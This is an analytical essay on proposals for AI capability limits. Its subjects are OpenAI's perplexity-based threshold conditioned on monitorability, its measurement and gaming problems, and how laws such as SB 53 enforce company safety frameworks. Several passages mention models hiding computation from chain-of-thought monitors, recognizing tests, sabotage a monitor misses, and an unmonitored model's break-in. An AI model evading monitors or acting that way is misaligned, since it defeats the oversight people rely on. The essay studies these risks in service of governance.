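Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on November 22. In his simplified account of AI development, a company builds a large computer and uses it to pre-train a compressor on a huge body of data. It then uses prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out the model's latent abilities. New and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, so he thinks a measure of compression is the best guide to where AI is heading. Ordinary benchmarks go out of date quickly. Those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless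 by GPT-4, because models had begun to get nearly everything right.

To support this, he published OpenAI's internal scores from GPT-3.5 onward. The first, second and last columns below come from the essay. The third, calculated from the second assuming natural logarithms, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
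|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems |
| The range ahead | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences add up over a long text. A model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does, because e^(100 × 0.15) ≈ 3.3 million.

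Pachocki worries that AI will soon speed up research on pre-training. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to the model at 0.76, which began solving long-standing questions one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in deep learning as soon as 2027, because researchers there have often missed simple ideas for years. AI should also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work would keep up.

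He therefore asks developers to agree on a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI that they must reach before any company's model passes the limit. Because lower scores are better, the limit would be a minimum score. Developers would then set further limits in the same way.

Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and he wants shared rules for testing such models and attacking their safety cases to be in place by the time anyone first uses one. He does not propose 0.70 as the first limit, but he gives no other figure for the future, so people could easily start to treat it as the limit, much as they gave McNamara's percentages more authority than he had claimed for them.

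### The statement by Altman and Brockman

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published on November 30, the day Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

The statement's first principle is that there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the test to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell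 what a model is doing and why. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that did not. Altman acknowledged some of this in a post on X, where he called the proposal "a high-level idea" and wrote that "the details will matter a lot" (reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

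OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. It also said the world would probably need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or compute. The 2026 proposal defines its measure of capability more precisely but does not include an inspection authority.

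Perplexity also fits the first principle badly. A limit "relative to people" requires a human score, but people are very bad at predicting the next token. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports an experiment in which people consistently did worse than a model about the size and quality of GPT-1, which could hardly write a coherent paragraph. By this measure, AI has been superhuman since before GPT-2. Nobody has yet shown how to compare models with people in some other way and then work out which perplexity score corresponds to the chosen level.

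### Scores from different companies

Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare across companies, because companies train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot, which helps OpenAI compare its own models, but Google and Anthropic can't use it unless OpenAI shares it. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph because, given their training data, their scores on code would be a poor guide to their general abilities.

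Scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 300 for each. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens, its score is 300 ÷ 300 = 1.0. If the second model's tokenizer uses longer tokens and needs only 250, its score is 300 ÷ 250 = 1.2. Under a limit of 1.1, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue, even though their models are equally good. Testers can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens, but differences in training data have no such simple correction.

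PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said the companies' scores are not directly comparable. Researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. They are right, because a model can be good at predicting what people write even when those people are wrong. Their point matters less for a safety limit than for a product, because an untruthful model can still be dangerous.

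### Three years of progress that hardly show

A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later-stage training and the move to reasoning models. The score began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large.

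If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity score, the limit would have allowed GPT-5.2, which reasons far better than GPT-4. It might also have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Compute thresholds can likewise block a model while allowing one that reasons better.

A change of tokenizer may explain some of the flat stretch. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores may not be corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model no better than GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The scores would therefore hide a real improvement of that size.

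The philosopher Toby Ord has a broader concern that the shape of the whole curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Measuring on code could also exaggerate the gains. If recent models trained on a larger share of code than their predecessors, they would have improved more at predicting OpenAI's code than at everything else. A second curve, measured on ordinary prose, would help to show whether the gains are general. The essay attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

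### Why nobody can say what a score means in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand. His table therefore describes only how scores and abilities were related at one company, and it gives no reason to expect any particular danger at 0.70.

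This makes a perplexity limit different from a threshold for biological weapons, which is tied to a specific danger that developers test for. Like a speed limit on an unfamiliar road, a perplexity limit is a precaution against dangers that might be there. Pachocki thinks developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that will matter most. A threshold for a known danger can't protect against one that nobody has thought of, so there is a reasonable case for having both kinds. However, a perplexity limit might delay a model that turns out to be harmless, and the developer could not easily prove it harmless by passing tests for known dangers.

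Choosing the number is even harder because nobody knows the floor, the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach on OpenAI's code. No model can reach 0, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The table below compares two hypothetical floors.

| If the lowest possible score is | Avoidable error removed from 0.91 to 0.76 | Avoidable error removed from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 15% |
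| 0.60 | 48% | 44% |

The next step of 0.07 would be modest with the lower floor, but with the higher floor it would remove nearly as large a share of the remaining error as the whole advance from GPT-4 to the model that solved the mathematics problems. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a safety margin of 0.02 might be more than enough at 0.90 but far too small at 0.65.

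### What a binding limit would reward

While perplexity was a research target, OpenAI's staff tried to lower it, and more capable models followed. If perplexity were used to set a limit, they would look for ways to make models more capable without lowering it. Goodhart's law is a warning about this kind of change, because the evidence linking perplexity to capability comes from a time when nobody had a reason to improve one without the other.

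A developer at the limit could still make its models more capable by spending on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools for its agents, none of which counts toward the limit. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests how much a developer could gain this way. These methods also produced the agents that caused OpenAI's incidents in July and September 2026, so a limit on pre-training could push companies toward the kind of development that led to those incidents.

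If a limit led developers to rely more on visible reasoning, though, it might make their models easier to monitor at a given level of ability. People and other AI systems can read reasoning that a model writes out, but an ability that a stronger base model uses without writing anything is harder to oversee. This benefit would disappear if further training made the written reasoning a less accurate record of what the model was doing.

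A perplexity limit would also give developers a reason to want their models to do poorly on the test, whereas evaluators usually worry that developers have inflated their scores by training on it. A model that had memorized the test would seem closer to the limit than it really was, so developers could leave similar text out of pre-training and teach it to the model later. They could also argue for a test full of unpredictable material, such as random identifiers in code, on which no model can score well. An outside body could reduce both problems by choosing varied text, keeping it secret and replacing it regularly, but it would have to run old models on each new set to keep the scores comparable.

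Developers could stop just short of this limit more easily than almost any other threshold in AI, because they can measure perplexity throughout a training run and can often forecast the final score from smaller runs. If the limit were 0.70, a company could stop at 0.701, and its model would on average give the correct token a probability only about 0.2 percent lower than a forbidden model at 0.699 would. The company could then use the compute it had saved for reinforcement learning.

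The rule would also have to specify when to take the score. Pachocki notes that research can blur the distinction between training phases, and a developer might end "pre-training" early and keep training the model on text under another name. Training a model to behave as an assistant can also make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so a score taken at the end might understate the underlying model's capability. Using the lowest score reached at any point in training would address both problems.

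None of this is evidence that OpenAI designed the proposal to suit itself. Such a limit would have restrained the company very little between 2023 and 2025, but its pre-training is now improving quickly. OpenAI has also given rivals information that companies normally keep secret. A rival could still reasonably object to a rule based on OpenAI's favorite measure and tested on OpenAI's code.

### Compared with compute

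One large advantage of perplexity limits over compute thresholds is that they account for gains in training efficiency. If a developer needs 10²⁶ operations to reach a score of 0.80 and better methods make training three times as efficient, the next developer can reach the same score with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the second model, but a perplexity limit would treat both models alike. This matters especially for the danger Pachocki describes, because a flood of new ideas about pre-training would let companies build much stronger models without more chips.

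Writing in a personal capacity, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing development but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around.

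An outsider can check compute much more easily than perplexity, because a cloud company can confirm the total. To verify a perplexity score, an inspector has to run the model on the test data, see the probabilities it assigns, and be sure that the company isn't hiding a better model. Anyone could run the test on a model whose weights are public, but by then it would be too late to stop the release. For other models, the outside assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let in could run it.

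No other developer had published comparable scores by late November. Mowshowitz calls on Anthropic and Google to do so, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. He adds that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative measure. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains equivalent scores, though Calvin says he has no private information.

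The proposal therefore depends on Altman and Brockman's phrase "alongside other evaluations." A low perplexity could trigger a thorough examination of a new base model before the company trains it further, while tests of hacking, biology and automated research would cover abilities that appear later. Either kind of result would be enough to require a review. Under this arrangement, GPT-5.2 would not have escaped attention merely because its base model resembled GPT-4. A company would also gain less by stopping at 0.701, since the other tests would still apply. The measure would be much weaker if it were used alone as a ban, which neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman propose.

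### Monitorability as the condition

Under OpenAI's new proposal, developers would have to stop when a model's capability score reached the first limit, and could continue only if they were able to monitor the model. The Hugging Face break-in, by a model that nobody was monitoring, helps to explain this condition.

The main method of oversight now is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's view that this may become less effective because advanced models may do more of their computation without showing it. Pachocki gives a successor to these monitors as an example of a suitable milestone, but does not say what it would have to do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*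 (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also does not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

A measurable version might require a monitor to catch at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers had instructed a model to attempt. A model following such an instruction may describe its plan openly, while a model pursuing its own aim might not, so the monitor could pass this test and still miss most real cases. Pachocki expects more capable models to be better at recognizing when people are testing them, so the test would become less reliable as developers came to rely on it more.

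Companies held at the limit would also want to pass the test, and some would train their models to do well on it instead of making them easier to understand. But this incentive has a benefit that the levee standard lacks, because a developer held at a perplexity limit could get past it by improving its monitoring. Shared limits would give every company at the frontier a commercial reason to pay for that research, and a method one of them discovered might help them all.

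How well this works depends on when the companies agree on the milestone. If they agree before any of them is close to the limit, none will know who would benefit from an easy test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already has a model with a better score than GPT-6.2, so the companies may have little time left to agree under those conditions.

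## Company thresholds written into law, and proposals for better ones

Governments had promised shared limits more than two years before OpenAI proposed them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI and aimed to have proposals ready for a summit in France, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. No common thresholds followed. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' thresholds still differed so much in scope and wording that outsiders could hardly compare them or check whether a model had crossed one.

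Lawmakers have given legal force to thresholds that companies wrote to plan safeguards and guide their own decisions. A regulator or court may now use the same words to decide whether a company broke the law.

### From a pledge to a legal duty

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Samsung Electronics, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a framework explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. The companies were to choose the thresholds themselves, though the UK Government announcement said they would take advice from their home governments "as appropriate". Other companies signed later. The pledge carried no penalty for breaking it, and when the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the 12 existing frameworks, six signatories,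 including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published one.

The European Union was the first to build on these documents. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets stated criteria for managing risk. The framework must define measurable tiers of capability, but the company chooses where to set them. Officials can object if the framework is too vague to use.

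California's SB 53 leaves more to the company, because it does not specify any thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer is "large" if it is above the law's compute line and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it uses outside assessors.

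The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. But the law does not specify how likely such an incident must be before a company has to stop, so a company could set its thresholds very high, follow them and still comply.

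Some duties apply regardless of the thresholds. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A California Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency.

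New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic harm and imposes similar duties. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but a court would have decided what it meant, and a company could not have changed the standard by editing its own framework.

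### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two companies each find that 1.2 percent of attempts to trick their model into giving dangerous help succeed. One company's framework promises to release a model only if the figure is below 1 percent, while the other's promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both release their models, the first company has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although the models are equally safe. A lawyer advising the first company would suggest removing the number. Setting a very high threshold gives a company similar protection, because it has no duty to act until a model reaches the threshold.

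The size of the penalty affects how strong this incentive is. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company the law counts as large. A fine this small gives a company little reason to keep a costly promise, but also little reason to weaken the promise in advance. The publicity and legal costs of a case could matter more than the fine. The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The incentive to weaken promises should therefore be stronger in Europe, although the Code's requirement for measurable tiers works against it.

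A company is also less likely to worry about a violation that nobody can find. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A company that expects to violate its framework can also change it. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to allow a company to raise a threshold, release a model the next week and explain the change afterward. The explanation would still be public, and a misleading one could be a violation, so the rule makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed.

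### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI tested how much of the 12 published frameworks an outsider could enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analyzing and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

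The "best practices combined" column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any company had written for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
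| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The largest gaps include the ones a regulator would most need filled. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none stated its tolerance as a combination of likelihood and severity. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Nine of the 12 scored zero on committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Seven frameworks did not mention internal audits.

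The scores measure companies' written promises. A company that ignores its detailed framework can score higher than one with strong private practices and a short framework. A company can also score well with a threshold that is clearly written but far too high. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so 34 percent is not a failing grade in the usual sense. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

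Even so, the results are a good guide to what SB 53 can enforce. Much of what the companies wrote is too vague for anyone to tell whether they have broken it. Several frameworks also measure risk against what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and the Anthropic framework that SaferAI scored let the company consider weakening its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them. A law that holds a company to its framework also lets it use these exceptions.

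### Whether frameworks have become weaker

Some companies weakened their frameworks in 2025. In its February draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications and "may notify" law enforcement. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests.

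Google DeepMind made its definitions less precise in September 2025. Its earlier framework gave an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating", which was double the 2020 to 2024 pace. The new version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no figure. Unlike the earlier version, it also let the company consider how much risk a model added beyond that from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes or for xAI's, though they accept that a company may simplify a public document while improving its internal practices.

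These revisions are consistent with the legal incentive, but there is no evidence that fear of penalties caused them. Both companies made their changes before California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The bill had been in the legislature since January and the EU had already published its Code, so they could have anticipated the duties. But a company whose new model has passed an old threshold has an obvious reason to drop the threshold even where no law applies. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, and gave a long explanation citing competition and uncertain tests.

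Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. SaferAI could have scored either this document or Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy, and chose the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. That difference would fit a company putting less in the document with legal force because it worried about liability, but the framework may also be narrower simply because the law asks for less.

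In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, applied "at face value" to that model and to "many models already". It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because that reading did not reflect the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. This is reasonable in an internal policy, where the people applying a threshold know what it is for. If the same wording were enforced in court, a judge would have to decide whether to follow it literally or apply it as Anthropic intended.

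### A common minimum

A shared minimum would prevent a company from gaining by weakening its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds, look for a level that all three already seem to accept, and pair it with a measurement that outsiders could repeat. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. The method gives a usable minimum for hacking and for automated AI research, but not for biological weapons.

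The hacking test is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. No model released before 2026 had finished the attack. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under its cyber threshold, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so its policy required no added safeguards for the more capable model. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but a shared minimum would have required them of both companies.

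The paper applies a statistical test so that the result does not depend on one lucky attempt. A model crosses the line if the lower end of a standard confidence interval, called Clopper–Pearson, is above zero. The trouble is that this happens after a single success. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25 percent, which is small but above zero. The number of attempts therefore largely determines how strict the threshold is. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has this chance of crossing it:

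in 10 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

in 50 attempts: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

The paper proposes that testers fix the number of attempts in advance. This helps only if someone other than the developer fixes it, because a company that chose its own number would want a low one.

For automated AI research, the proposed minimum is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend, sustained for at least three months. The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. In the paper's example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. The baseline is the rise from 122 to 138 over the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

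recent pace = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

baseline = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

acceleration = 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7 times

Mythos Preview was therefore well short of the line. It would have needed a gain of about 30 points instead of 16.

The paper treats a fivefold pace for three months as equivalent to Anthropic's twofold pace for a year because each produces one extra year of progress, but the two rules can give very different results. A company that progressed at four times the old pace for three years would gain nine extra years of progress without crossing the fivefold threshold, though it would far exceed Anthropic's if automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The minimum is meant to be one that every company already accepts, so it is easy to agree on but too high to catch a slower acceleration.

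It is also sensitive to release dates. If a company gained 21 points in 91 days, its pace would be 5.1 times the baseline. Releasing the same model a week later would lower the pace to 4.8 times, which is below the threshold. The paper recommends using the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date.

According to the paper, nobody can set a defensible minimum in biology yet, because no existing test is at once hard enough for current models, validated by several groups and broad enough to cover a whole attack. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest. People using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just under 2, the level the company had set in advance as a signal. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margin of error, so they can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

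The proposal is to ask experts how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and to count only improvements at the practical stages that are now hardest, on the grounds that better planning does little for an attacker who still fails in the laboratory. But in the paper's model, the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling the chance at any stage doubles the total. An increase in the total from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent is small in absolute terms, but a rule based on the ratio would treat it like any other doubling.

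### Starting from harm

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend a way to justify capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company or government first sets a risk threshold, which is the most expected harm it will accept. Analysts then model how a capability would lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where expected harm would exceed the risk threshold. Staff base decisions on the capability threshold because they can measure whether a model has reached it, and the risk threshold justifies its level. If defenses improve or attackers change, analysts can revise the capability threshold without reconsidering how much harm is acceptable.

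Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts a year with a 10 percent success rate and $200,000 of damage per success cause $20 million of harm. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15 percent, the total is $45 million, an increase of $25 million. The same model adds less harm if fewer attackers can use it.

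Anterola and colleagues apply this method to hacking and estimate that open commercial access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm under $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of that level. The estimate scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which the paper puts at $500 billion a year. That cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the permitted access at about 7 percent for the lowest figure and 0.7 percent for the highest. The researchers say that many of the other inputs are their own guesses. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders.

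The $1 billion limit comes from SB 53, where it describes the damage from one incident and helps define which risks are catastrophic. The paper instead uses it as a benchmark for expected harm added over a whole year, most of it from many small frauds and break-ins. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure as a rough reference. A later reader could easily cite it as the level of annual harm that California accepts, though the legislature never set such a level.

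Starting from harm therefore helps with the change-of-use problem only if people record the reasoning alongside the number. Anyone who proposes using a threshold for a new decision can then check its assumptions, which they couldn't do from the capability score alone. The $68 billion estimate, for example, is based on a particular kind of access, so it can't justify a rule about training.

### Other ways to keep a threshold to its purpose

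A more direct approach is to set a separate threshold for each decision. The experts surveyed by Schuett, Choi and colleagues distinguished between uses of training compute, accepting it more readily as a filter than as the only basis for calling a risk unacceptable. The hacking proposal also has separate levels for finding software flaws and for completing an attack. Under that proposal, reaching the lowest level should trigger safeguards and scrutiny but should not decide release by itself. McNamara's memo included a similar caution about targeting, but others still read his criterion as a war plan. A law could do more by stating which decision each threshold governs and requiring a new justification for any other use.

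In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), Matteo Pistillo proposes standard lists of precursor capabilities, which are simpler abilities that a model would need before it had a dangerous one. Anthropic already treats skill at predicting what a biological sequence does as a necessary but not sufficient early sign of the ability to help with novel weapons. A standards body could maintain the lists so that a company could not leave out an ability its next model was about to acquire. Precursors are well suited to triggering a review but would make poor release limits, because many of them are useful in ordinary science. A company that trained a model to fail tests for them would damage legitimate work without necessarily removing the danger.

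Safety margins allow for measurement error, and the right size depends on the test. In the hacking simulation, models improved by up to 59 percent when testers gave them 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. A company that tests with few tokens could therefore badly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. It could lower the threshold or, better, test with more tokens than it expects attackers to use. Even then, a margin designed for a release decision would not suit a security team planning a year ahead.

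An expiry date would force people to ask whether a threshold still suited its purpose. FEMA's levee rule dates from 1986 and is still in force, partly because keeping it required no decision. SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks every year and the state to recommend updates to the law's main definitions, but an old threshold stays in place if nobody changes it. An expiry date would also give a company a regular opportunity to choose an easier threshold, and a strong reason to do so if a new model was nearly ready. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by keeping the old threshold in force until an outside body approved its replacement.

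Outside measurement would help most against gaming. G42 promises yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's scaling policy promised a review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review would not reveal that a threshold was too high. Outsiders can already run the hacking simulation, but to judge whether a release is safe, they would also need to know how often banned users get back in, how often monitoring misses attacks and how well the company protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues note that no regulator can yet compel companies to provide this evidence for a shared minimum. Independent testing can make a number more trustworthy, but people may then be less inclined to question it if a government applies it to the wrong decision.

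### The objection from nuclear and defense safety

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to letting AI developers set these thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that societies already have risk tolerances for systems that can kill people, starting with those set for nuclear systems during the Cold War. In their view, AI companies and allied safety groups have replaced established safety methods with loosely defined ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism" and worry most about the military, which could adopt AI models that would not meet the standards for other defense systems. They also think the public should decide how much risk to life is acceptable.

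SaferAI's results support part of this. The best framework scored 34 percent when measured against practice in older high-risk industries, and no company stated what probability of severe harm would be unacceptable. A law that holds companies to such frameworks may give the frameworks an official standing they haven't earned.

The reply is that there are no agreed risk estimates for frontier AI to compare with a nuclear-style limit. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of deaths are all guesses, and there are no past cases to check them against. A government could require the yearly chance of such an attack to be below one in a million, but no company could show whether its model met the limit. Staff can at least test whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

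This is a good reply when the danger is that a member of the public will misuse a model. It is a poor one when someone wants to put the model into a system that already has a risk limit. Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of operation. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets it, testers need about 300,000 hours of realistic operation without a dangerous failure:

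ln 20 × 100,000 ≈ 300,000 hours

Testing would take 34 years with one copy, or about four months with 100 copies running at once. A developer that replaced the model after three months would have to start again unless it could show that the old results still applied. This requirement may rule out frontier models for some uses, but the existing limit is meant to rule out systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate. A model's rating as High or below CB-2 is not evidence of how often it would fail in a reactor's control room or a weapon.
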